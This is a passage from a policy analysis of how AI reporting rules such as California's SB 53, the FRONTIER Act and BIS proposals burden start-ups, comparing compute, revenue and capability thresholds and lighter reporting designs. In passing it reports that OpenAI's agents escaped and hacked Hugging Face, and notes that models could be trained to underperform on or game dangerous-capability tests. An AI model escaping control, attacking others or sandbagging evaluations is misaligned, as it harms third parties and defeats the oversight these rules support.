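A cloud company that had to report its clusters might pass the cost on to the start-ups that rent its chips, but this would add very little to their bills. Suppose the company with 50,000 B200s spent $356,000 a year on its reports, which is ten times what a full developer's report would cost based on BIS's estimate of the hours. If it rented out each chip 70% of the time at $3 an hour, it would have to charge about a tenth of a cent more per hour to recover this. A start-up renting 1,000 chips for 90 days would pay an extra $2,500 on a bill of $6.5 million.

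There is no evidence that cluster operators pass compliance costs on to start-ups. They currently have none to pass on, because the laws in California and New York put duties only on developers. The vetoed SB 1047 could have affected start-ups more, because it required operators to check their customers. A start-up might have waited longer for its chips during these checks, and a delay of a few weeks could have hurt it more than a higher price.

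#### Questions from customers

Large companies often protect themselves by asking their suppliers to prove that they comply with the law. An article on Mondaq suggests that companies using AI models review their vendor relationships and perhaps require developers by contract to hand over their transparency reports and safety frameworks.

A bank might send a start-up a questionnaire based on SB 53. A start-up that builds on another company's model may find this easy to answer, because it can forward the documents the large developer has already published. A start-up that trained its own small model has more difficulty, because the bank's lawyers might not accept the answer that it is far below the threshold. It could end up writing a safety framework that no law requires in order to make the sale.

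Some firms may also pay to find out that they are exempt. National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) advises companies that "develop or deploy" frontier models to analyse whether the law applies to them, although the law's duties fall on developers. Law firms write most of this advice, and they earn money when companies follow it. Nobody seems to have measured how many start-ups have followed it or received such questionnaires.

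#### Staying under a threshold

When duties begin at a certain size, a firm has a reason to stay below that size. Trebbi and Zhang cite a 2016 study by Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen of France, where many labour rules begin at 50 employees and an unusual number of firms stop growing at 49.

Developers could also use less computing power to stay under the threshold, but this would seldom be worthwhile. The start-up that planned to use 1.2 × 10^26 operations would have to give up a sixth of its training. That training was worth $21 million to its investors, who would hardly sacrifice it to avoid a report that costs a few tens of thousands of dollars. A developer planning to use 1.01 × 10^26 operations might well cut 1%, but its model would be practically as good.

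The incentive to stay below a threshold is stronger where crossing it brings heavier duties. A European developer at 1.1 × 10^25 operations could avoid red-teaming, risk assessment and incident reports by cutting its training compute by a tenth. It is not known whether any developer has done this. Developers often keep their training totals secret, so an outsider could not easily tell if many models fell just below the threshold.

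SB 53's revenue threshold is unlikely to have this effect, since few companies would turn away customers to stay below $500 million. Moving revenue to a sister company wouldn't help, because the law adds up the revenue of companies under common control.

#### Wary investors

Investors look years ahead, so they may care less about today's threshold than about where legislators will set the next one. The GDPR studies offer some support for this idea. Wagman reported that deals for consumer businesses fell significantly between the law's passage in 2016 and its start in 2018, and the number of new apps also began to fall before the law applied. Across all ventures, though, the effect was much smaller before the 2018 start than after it.

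A follow-up by Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, suggests how this might work. After the GDPR, American investors were less likely to lead a group of investors in a European venture or to invest in one alone. The lead investor usually examines the company and negotiates the terms, so it has to understand the law that applies. Lead investors also tended to be closer to the ventures they backed. An American start-up with American investors would have less of this problem, while one that hopes to sell in Europe or raise money abroad might have more.

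Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told The Washington Times that Biden's order was like a sword hanging over the industry that "need not fall to do the damage". He was mainly talking about informal pressure on companies, but the possibility of a lower threshold has a similar effect on a start-up's prospects.

Investors have reason to worry that thresholds could be lowered. California's AB 1 would lower the threshold for models from 10^26 operations to 10^25, less than a year after SB 53 took effect. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies the policy should cover as one of the choices California makes in implementing the law. The July version of the FRONTIER Act offered investors more assurance, because officials could raise its thresholds but not lower them.

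No study has tested whether compute thresholds have reduced investment in AI start-ups. Some young developers have raised several times the cost of a training run at the threshold, so investors have not stopped funding start-ups. But the thresholds may have had a smaller effect, such as making it harder for lesser-known companies to raise $20 million.

### Whether duties on large firms help small ones

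Supporters of thresholds reply that if the heavy duties apply only to the largest developers, the rule should make competition slightly easier for start-ups, because they avoid a cost that their larger rivals bear. Trebbi and Zhang's results fit this argument, since the smallest firms spend the lowest share of their wage bill on compliance.

The exemption for companies earning less than $500 million a year is also evidence against part of Sheridan's argument. Microsoft and Google both called for regulation before Biden signed his order, which might suggest that they wanted rules their smaller competitors could not afford. That strategy would make little sense with this exemption, though it would work if the rule applied equally to everyone.

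Reporting rules help start-ups as little as they harm them. If a report costs too little to stop a start-up from training a model, it also costs too little to slow down a company with $50 billion in revenue. A start-up would gain a real advantage only from rules that restrict what the largest developers can do, such as the limits on research computing in California's SB 27, which go far beyond reporting.

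Small firms may gain more from the information that is disclosed. A start-up can read the published frameworks and copy the parts that suit it, which costs much less than developing its own. Start-ups that build on large developers' models also need to know when those models misbehave. OpenAI's agents escaped and hacked Hugging Face, a far smaller company than OpenAI. California's law did not require OpenAI to report the hack. A broader reporting duty on the largest developers could have warned other companies in the same position.

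## Ways to set reporting duties that small firms can meet

Drafters of a reporting rule must choose what triggers it, how much firms must report and how often, and what help to give them. The trigger matters most to small firms, because a firm clearly outside the rule doesn't have to report at all.

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must consider how early a developer can tell that the law will cover it, preferably before training begins. It must also consider how complicated this is to determine and whether outsiders can check the answer.

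These criteria suit start-ups well. A founder who knows early whether the reporting duty applies can budget for compliance when raising money for a training run, and a simple definition saves the cost of a lawyer. If outsiders can check whether a start-up is covered, it can prove to a bank that it is exempt, and may not have to write a safety framework just to win a customer.

The department's first yearly recommendations, which will be only advisory, are due by 1 January 2027. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* listed none in August 2026, and the department does not appear to have published any since. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered, but amendments replaced this power with the recommendations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and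 Consumer Protection.

A separate set of state recommendations could matter more to small firms. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the Governor of California on 18 November, recommends baseline standards for all AI developers. These standards would have no threshold to exempt start-ups, so the burden would depend entirely on what they require. According to Mowshowitz, AB 1 and SB 27 carry out the administration's recommendations and in places go further.

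### Fixed and adjustable compute thresholds

A fixed training threshold does well on California's criteria. Developers plan their computing before a large run, so they know in advance whether they will cross the threshold. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that anyone with those bills could calculate the total computing used. A cluster threshold can be just as simple, but only if the rule specifies one numerical precision.

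A fixed threshold goes out of date in two ways. Chips get cheaper, so the threshold covers smaller firms every year. Training methods also improve, so developers need less computing power to train an equally capable model. Research cited in the same article found that better methods have the same effect as doubling the computing budget every nine months.

At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations to reach takes 10^25 two and a half years later. If computing speed per dollar also grows 1.3 times a year, the cost of reaching it falls from $105 million to about $5 million. Regulators therefore have a reason to raise the threshold as chips get cheaper, but also a reason to lower it as methods improve.

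A legislature can leave this judgement to an agency. The European Commission, for example, can raise or lower the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. Congress could let an American agency change a threshold first and take public comments afterwards, which would be much faster than the usual process. Congress should also set a date for each review. Federal agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear interval, such as every two years, according to a survey the article cites.

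An adjustable threshold is harder to plan for than a fixed one. Suppose a start-up raises money in January for a run of 8 × 10^25 operations in October, and in June the agency lowers the threshold from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25. The start-up now has reporting duties that its investors didn't budget for. A rule could prevent this by applying a lowered threshold only to runs that begin at least a year after the announcement. An increase could take effect immediately, since it only removes duties.

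Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary for AI security could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. A start-up below the threshold would therefore stay there unless it used more computing or Congress changed the law.

But if training methods keep improving, a model trained with 10^25 operations could become as dangerous as the ones the bill was written for, and the under secretary could not end its developer's exemption. Congress would have to do that, and it has not yet passed any of the major frontier AI bills. Requiring a year's notice before any decrease in the threshold would give start-ups most of the same protection with less risk.

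Another proposal is to count "effective compute", which adjusts for better training methods much as economists adjust prices for inflation. A threshold might be 10^25 operations at 2023 levels of efficiency. This would address one reason thresholds become outdated, but there is no agreed way to calculate effective compute. A small firm could use the measure only if the agency published a conversion factor each year, and developers would dispute that factor.

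### Adding a test of money

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered a newly trained model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. The start-up with a $126 million run would have met both conditions. If computing speed per dollar grew by a factor of 1.3 a year, the same run would cost about $75 million two years later, and the start-up would be exempt even though it used just as many operations.

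A cost threshold automatically removes smaller developers as prices fall, but it also makes the duty to report depend on the price of a chip-hour. A run of 1.01 × 10^26 operations costs about $106 million at $3 per chip-hour and $88 million at $2.50, so a developer with a good discount could avoid reporting while a rival paying more could not. The rule should therefore specify a standard price. In a sample law, O'Keefe and Frazier value the computing at fair market rates, which also covers developers that own their chips and have no invoice.

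SB 53 uses company revenue instead, but only to decide who has the heavier duties. As the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains, the law combines a test of the model with a test of the developer to avoid burdening smaller companies. A firm can easily determine its revenue early, because the law uses the figure from the previous calendar year.

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert group that the governor had asked for advice set out principles for regulating frontier models. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) reports that the group warned against relying on a property of the developer, such as its number of employees, because such a test might overlook important companies. The group thought that training compute might be the most attractive option.

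A revenue test does not cover a laboratory with $3 billion from investors and no product. Under SB 53, such a laboratory still has the basic duties, because those depend only on computing, but it does not have to publish a safety framework.

A test based on total spending on AI research or computing would cover this laboratory. It is harder to apply, since a firm has to decide whether the salary of an engineer who works on both the model and the website counts as AI spending. Outsiders would also have trouble checking a private company's answer.

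The laboratory also falls outside the FRONTIER Act's large tier, which requires both high revenue and high spending. The tier would cover the laboratory if either were enough, but the revenue threshold would then have to be much higher to exclude the start-up that earns $20 million a year.

### Counting affiliates

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both count the revenue of affiliates, so a company with $800 million in revenue can't pass as a small developer by training its models in a subsidiary that earns $30 million. The FRONTIER Act also uses a 36-month measurement period, which makes it harder to avoid reporting duties by moving revenue or spending from one year to the next.

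Counting affiliates can also misclassify firms. If a venture fund controls both a start-up and a retailer with $600 million in revenue, the retailer's revenue may make the start-up count as large. A drafter could avoid this by excluding companies that share only a financial investor. On the other hand, if a technology giant supplies all of a start-up's computing and owns 30% of the start-up without controlling it, the giant's revenue probably wouldn't count. No definition based on control will work well for that arrangement.

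SB 53 also has a gap, because its affiliate clause combines companies' revenue but not their computing. One company could train a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and pass it to a sister company, which adds another 5 × 10^25. The model would exceed the threshold of 10^26 operations, but neither company would have used that many itself. A court might reject this arrangement, but it would be better for the law to add up affiliates' computing too.

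Some scholars want regulators to monitor computing below the threshold to find developers that split or outsource a training run. That would catch more evasion, but it would require collecting information about the small firms that the threshold was supposed to exempt.

### Measured capability instead of computing

The Center for Data Innovation told BIS that computing power is a poor measure of risk, because some models that use a lot of it may be harmless, while a model that uses less but performs better could be far more dangerous. It wanted BIS to base its thresholds on performance and change them as AI improved. It also noted that the AI Safety Institute, another part of the Commerce Department, had already recommended in draft guidelines from July 2024 that models be assessed by their capabilities.

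The Center is right that small models can be dangerous. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of MegaSyn, a tool for designing drug molecules. When researchers set it to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, it found tens of thousands in under six hours, including known chemical weapons. According to the same article, current methods can also improve a general-purpose model after its main training run by as much as using 5 to 30 times the training compute would. At the top of that range, a model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations could match one trained with 1.2 × 10^26.

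A poorly funded firm could build a dangerous model and be exempt from every American law with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Such a firm may also be the least likely to have a red team or good security. California's legislators acknowledge in the findings of AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

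Measured capability is a bad reporting trigger for small firms. A developer can only test a model reliably once it exists, so a start-up would have to raise the money, train the model and pay for the tests before finding out whether the rule applied. The tests can cost far more than a report, and even firms that turned out to be exempt would have to pay for them.

Test results are also hard to trust. A model may do well on a test because the questions were in its training data, or badly because the tester worded the prompts poorly. There is no standard method, so two competent evaluators can disagree about a model near the threshold. A developer could also train its model to do badly on the tests that trigger the rule. It is much harder to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability than to show that it has one.

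The Center's argument therefore supports adding to a compute threshold more strongly than it supports replacing one. The EU has added to its threshold by letting the Commission designate a model below 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of models above the threshold. Most small firms never have to think about this power. However, it depends on officials noticing the right model, and they may notice only after the developer has released it, when any published weights can't be recalled.

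A lower threshold for particular fields would trigger reporting earlier. Biden's order set one for biology, at 10^23 operations. But a regulator may find it hard to verify how much of a model's training data was biological, and much of the burden would fall on small biotechnology companies. A rule could instead require any developer, whatever its size, to report a listed dangerous ability if it finds one. This would cost most firms nothing, but a firm could avoid the duty by not testing for such abilities.

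### How the triggers compare

The table scores the main designs on California's three criteria. The scores are rough judgements and assume that a compute threshold comes with a standard method for counting operations.

| Trigger | Known before training | Simple | Outsiders can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | Yes | Yes | Mostly, from cloud bills | Cheaper to cross every year |
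| Threshold an agency can move | Yes, if it gives notice | Yes | Mostly | The agency may act late |
| Threshold that can only rise | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Misses dangerous models that need less computing |
| Computing plus cost of the run | Mostly | Only with a standard price | Mostly | Exempts dangerous models as prices fall |
| Computing plus revenue | Yes | Yes | Partly | Misses rich laboratories without sales |
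| Computing plus AI spending | Mostly | No | Poorly | Disputes over what counts |
| Measured capability | No | No | Poorly | Exempt firms pay for tests |
| Compute threshold plus power to designate | Nearly always | Yes | Mostly | Officials have to notice the model |

A sensible rule would combine more than one of these approaches. It could require a short report from firms above a compute threshold, which an agency could change with notice, and more from those above a high limit on either revenue or spending. A power to designate individual models would cover the rare small firm with a very dangerous one. This is more complicated than using a single threshold, but a start-up would normally have to check only the compute threshold.

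### Lighter reports

#### Annual reports

CCIA asked for one or two reports a year instead of four, arguing that quarterly reports would also burden BIS, which would have to review a large amount of information quickly. An annual report would save a small firm from assembling the same people four times a year.

With annual reporting, a firm could start and finish a training run before the government hears about it. If reports are due on 15 January, a start-up could decide in February to train a model and finish in April, nine months before its next report. The rule could require a short notice before each run above the threshold, giving the planned number of operations, the dates, the location of the chips and a contact. A start-up that trains one large model a year would then send one notice and one report.

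SB 53 already gives the largest companies some choice about when they report, and it would be odd to give small firms less. Every three months, these companies must send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, but they can set another reasonable schedule in writing, according to the National Law Review.

#### A one-line notice when nothing has changed

CCIA suggested a short confirmation for models and clusters already reported, which would take minutes if the rule defines what counts as a change. Without a definition, the owner of 24,000 B200s might not know whether installing another 50 requires a new report. The rule could require one only if the cluster's theoretical maximum rises by more than 10%, which would take more than 2,400 additional B200s, or if the owner or location changes.

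Firms might also keep confirming a report that is no longer accurate. LawAI's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* warns that firms commonly give regulators inaccurate or outdated data. Requiring a full report every third year would limit this problem. A firm that drops below the threshold should be able to send one final notice instead of the seven quarterly confirmations BIS proposed.

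#### A short form for cluster owners

An owner that trains no models could fill in a form with its name and address, the cluster's location, the number of each kind of chip, and the cluster's theoretical maximum computing speed at a stated numerical precision. The text of the rule should include this form, which the 2024 proposal included only in its introduction. Otherwise, the agency could send a chip-rental company a long list of questions about red-teaming.

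The owner may later start training models on its own chips, so the form needs a question about this. It should also state who must fill it in. If the duty falls on whoever owns the chips, landlords and tenants do not have to file.

#### Reports by cloud companies

A cloud company could report its customers' computing use for them. It already records their chip-hours for billing, so it could send the government each large customer's total, with a copy to the customer. The start-up's run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations takes about 42 million H100-hours, so any cloud company would notice it.

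This works less well if the start-up rents from two companies. Each would see 21 million hours, or 6 × 10^25 operations, and neither would know that the total was over the threshold. The rule could require both companies to report any customer that reaches a quarter of the threshold, around 9 million H100-hours, or 1,000 chips running all year. The government could then add up each customer's usage. It would also receive the names of many start-ups well below the threshold, and some that only run chatbots, because a bill doesn't show what the chips were doing.

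Cloud companies can't describe a tenant's security or test results, so the tenant would still have to write that part. Several cloud companies, including Google and Microsoft, also train their own models, and a start-up would not want to tell a competitor about its next one. A drafter should limit cloud companies' reports to chip-hours and forbid the companies from asking tenants for more. SB 1047 went further by requiring customer checks, which the Carnegie Endowment lists among the provisions that drew criticism.

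#### One report for several governments

California, New York and Illinois, whose laws overlap, could agree on one form and one website, with a few extra questions for each state. A start-up would then describe its model only once. California's Department of Technology must already recommend definitions that match federal ones where those fit the law's purposes, which could help the states agree.

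Even with a shared form, the states would have to agree on a deadline for reporting incidents, on what counts as an incident, and on who may read the answers. Agreeing on what counts as an incident is harder than agreeing on a form. A single website holding every developer's reports would also be an attractive target for hackers.

#### More time for first reports

Small firms that have never reported before have a better claim to extra time than the largest developers, which already have most of the documents, though CCIA wanted a longer deadline for every firm. If a quarterly report takes 833 hours, the high estimate, a start-up would need nearly five people to finish it in 30 days but fewer than two if it had 90 days.

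It is reasonable to give small firms extra time for long descriptions of security and testing, but not for the notice before a training run or for reports of theft or other serious incidents. A run at the threshold can take less than a month, so the government might not get a delayed notice until the model was finished.

### Templates and guidance

An agency can publish its questions in advance, as the EU did with its documentation form. A filled-in example for an imaginary start-up would help even more, because it would show how much detail the agency wants. But firms might copy the example, and the agency would then learn little about what they do.

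CCIA wanted BIS to publish guidance on measuring computing and to list activities that don't count as training. Such a list would especially help start-ups that fine-tune other companies' models. An agency could also offer a calculator in which a firm enters its chips, hours and precision. It could promise not to penalize anyone who relied on the calculator honestly.

For harder cases, a firm should be able to ask whether the rule covers it and get a written answer by a fixed date. Answering these requests takes staff, which small agencies often lack. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that a government AI system could answer them almost at once. The system could keep the firm's information from human regulators unless a dispute arose later, so a start-up could ask without worrying about prompting an investigation.

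### AI tools that do the work

O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI to test models, compile reports, follow changes in the law, turn those changes into company procedures and write to regulators. Some developers already use AI systems to look for weaknesses in other models. Such tools should help small firms most, because a start-up could buy one instead of hiring a compliance department.

Some compliance work would remain even if firms used AI. An AI system that works only on computers can't guard a data centre, and some red-teaming needs people. AI also can't shorten a waiting period. If a law makes a start-up wait six months before releasing a model's weights, the start-up loses six months of sales.

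They also propose an "automatability trigger", under which a duty takes effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. Their example is a law against exporting a model without permission if it took more than $10 million of computing and would greatly help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. Testing whether a model would give such help currently relies heavily on human experts, whom a large company can afford but a smaller one may not be able to.

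The law would take effect a month after the commerce secretary found that a suitable automated test existed. The test would have to be wrong no more than 1% of the time in either direction, cost at most $10,000 per model, be available to every covered firm on fair terms, and produce an easily readable summary. The numbers are illustrative, but $10,000 would be 0.1% of the cost of the smallest model covered.

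Compute and revenue thresholds are meant to put compliance costs only on firms that can afford them. An automatability trigger limits the cost for every firm, including those that have just crossed a threshold.

Even with an error rate of 1%, half the developers the test flags could be flagged by mistake. If two models out of 200 are dangerous, the test will probably find both, but it will also wrongly flag about two of the other 198. Some of the developers wrongly flagged might be start-ups that can't easily pay for a second opinion. O'Keefe and Frazier want the test's summary to allow a further human review, and the law should specify who pays for it.

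The larger problem is that dangerous models may arrive before the tool that makes the law affordable, and there would be no law in the meantime. Someone trying to build a model that designs pathogens could also misuse the test by training the model to score highly on it. For a reporting rule, a compromise would be to require the short notices and incident reports immediately and delay only the expensive parts, such as detailed biological testing.

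Governments could also reward firms for using approved tools, for example with fewer inspections or a presumption that they complied. O'Keefe and Frazier would deny these benefits to a firm that gave the tool incomplete information. They also suggest waiting until several vendors sell a suitable tool, so that a single vendor can't overcharge start-ups.

How well such tools work is still uncertain. Many companies already claim to automate compliance, but O'Keefe and Frazier advise scepticism of these claims because the companies are looking for customers. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, also from January 2026, argues that AI developers will need automated compliance, but found that researchers had not yet specified exactly how the algorithms should work.

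An agency could test the drafting tools itself before recommending any. It could give each tool the records of a fictional start-up with a missing access log, a wrong training total and a failed safety test, and count how many of these problems the finished report discloses. A tool that leaves out the failed test could harm a small firm more than having no tool would, because the founder would probably have to certify that the report was complete.
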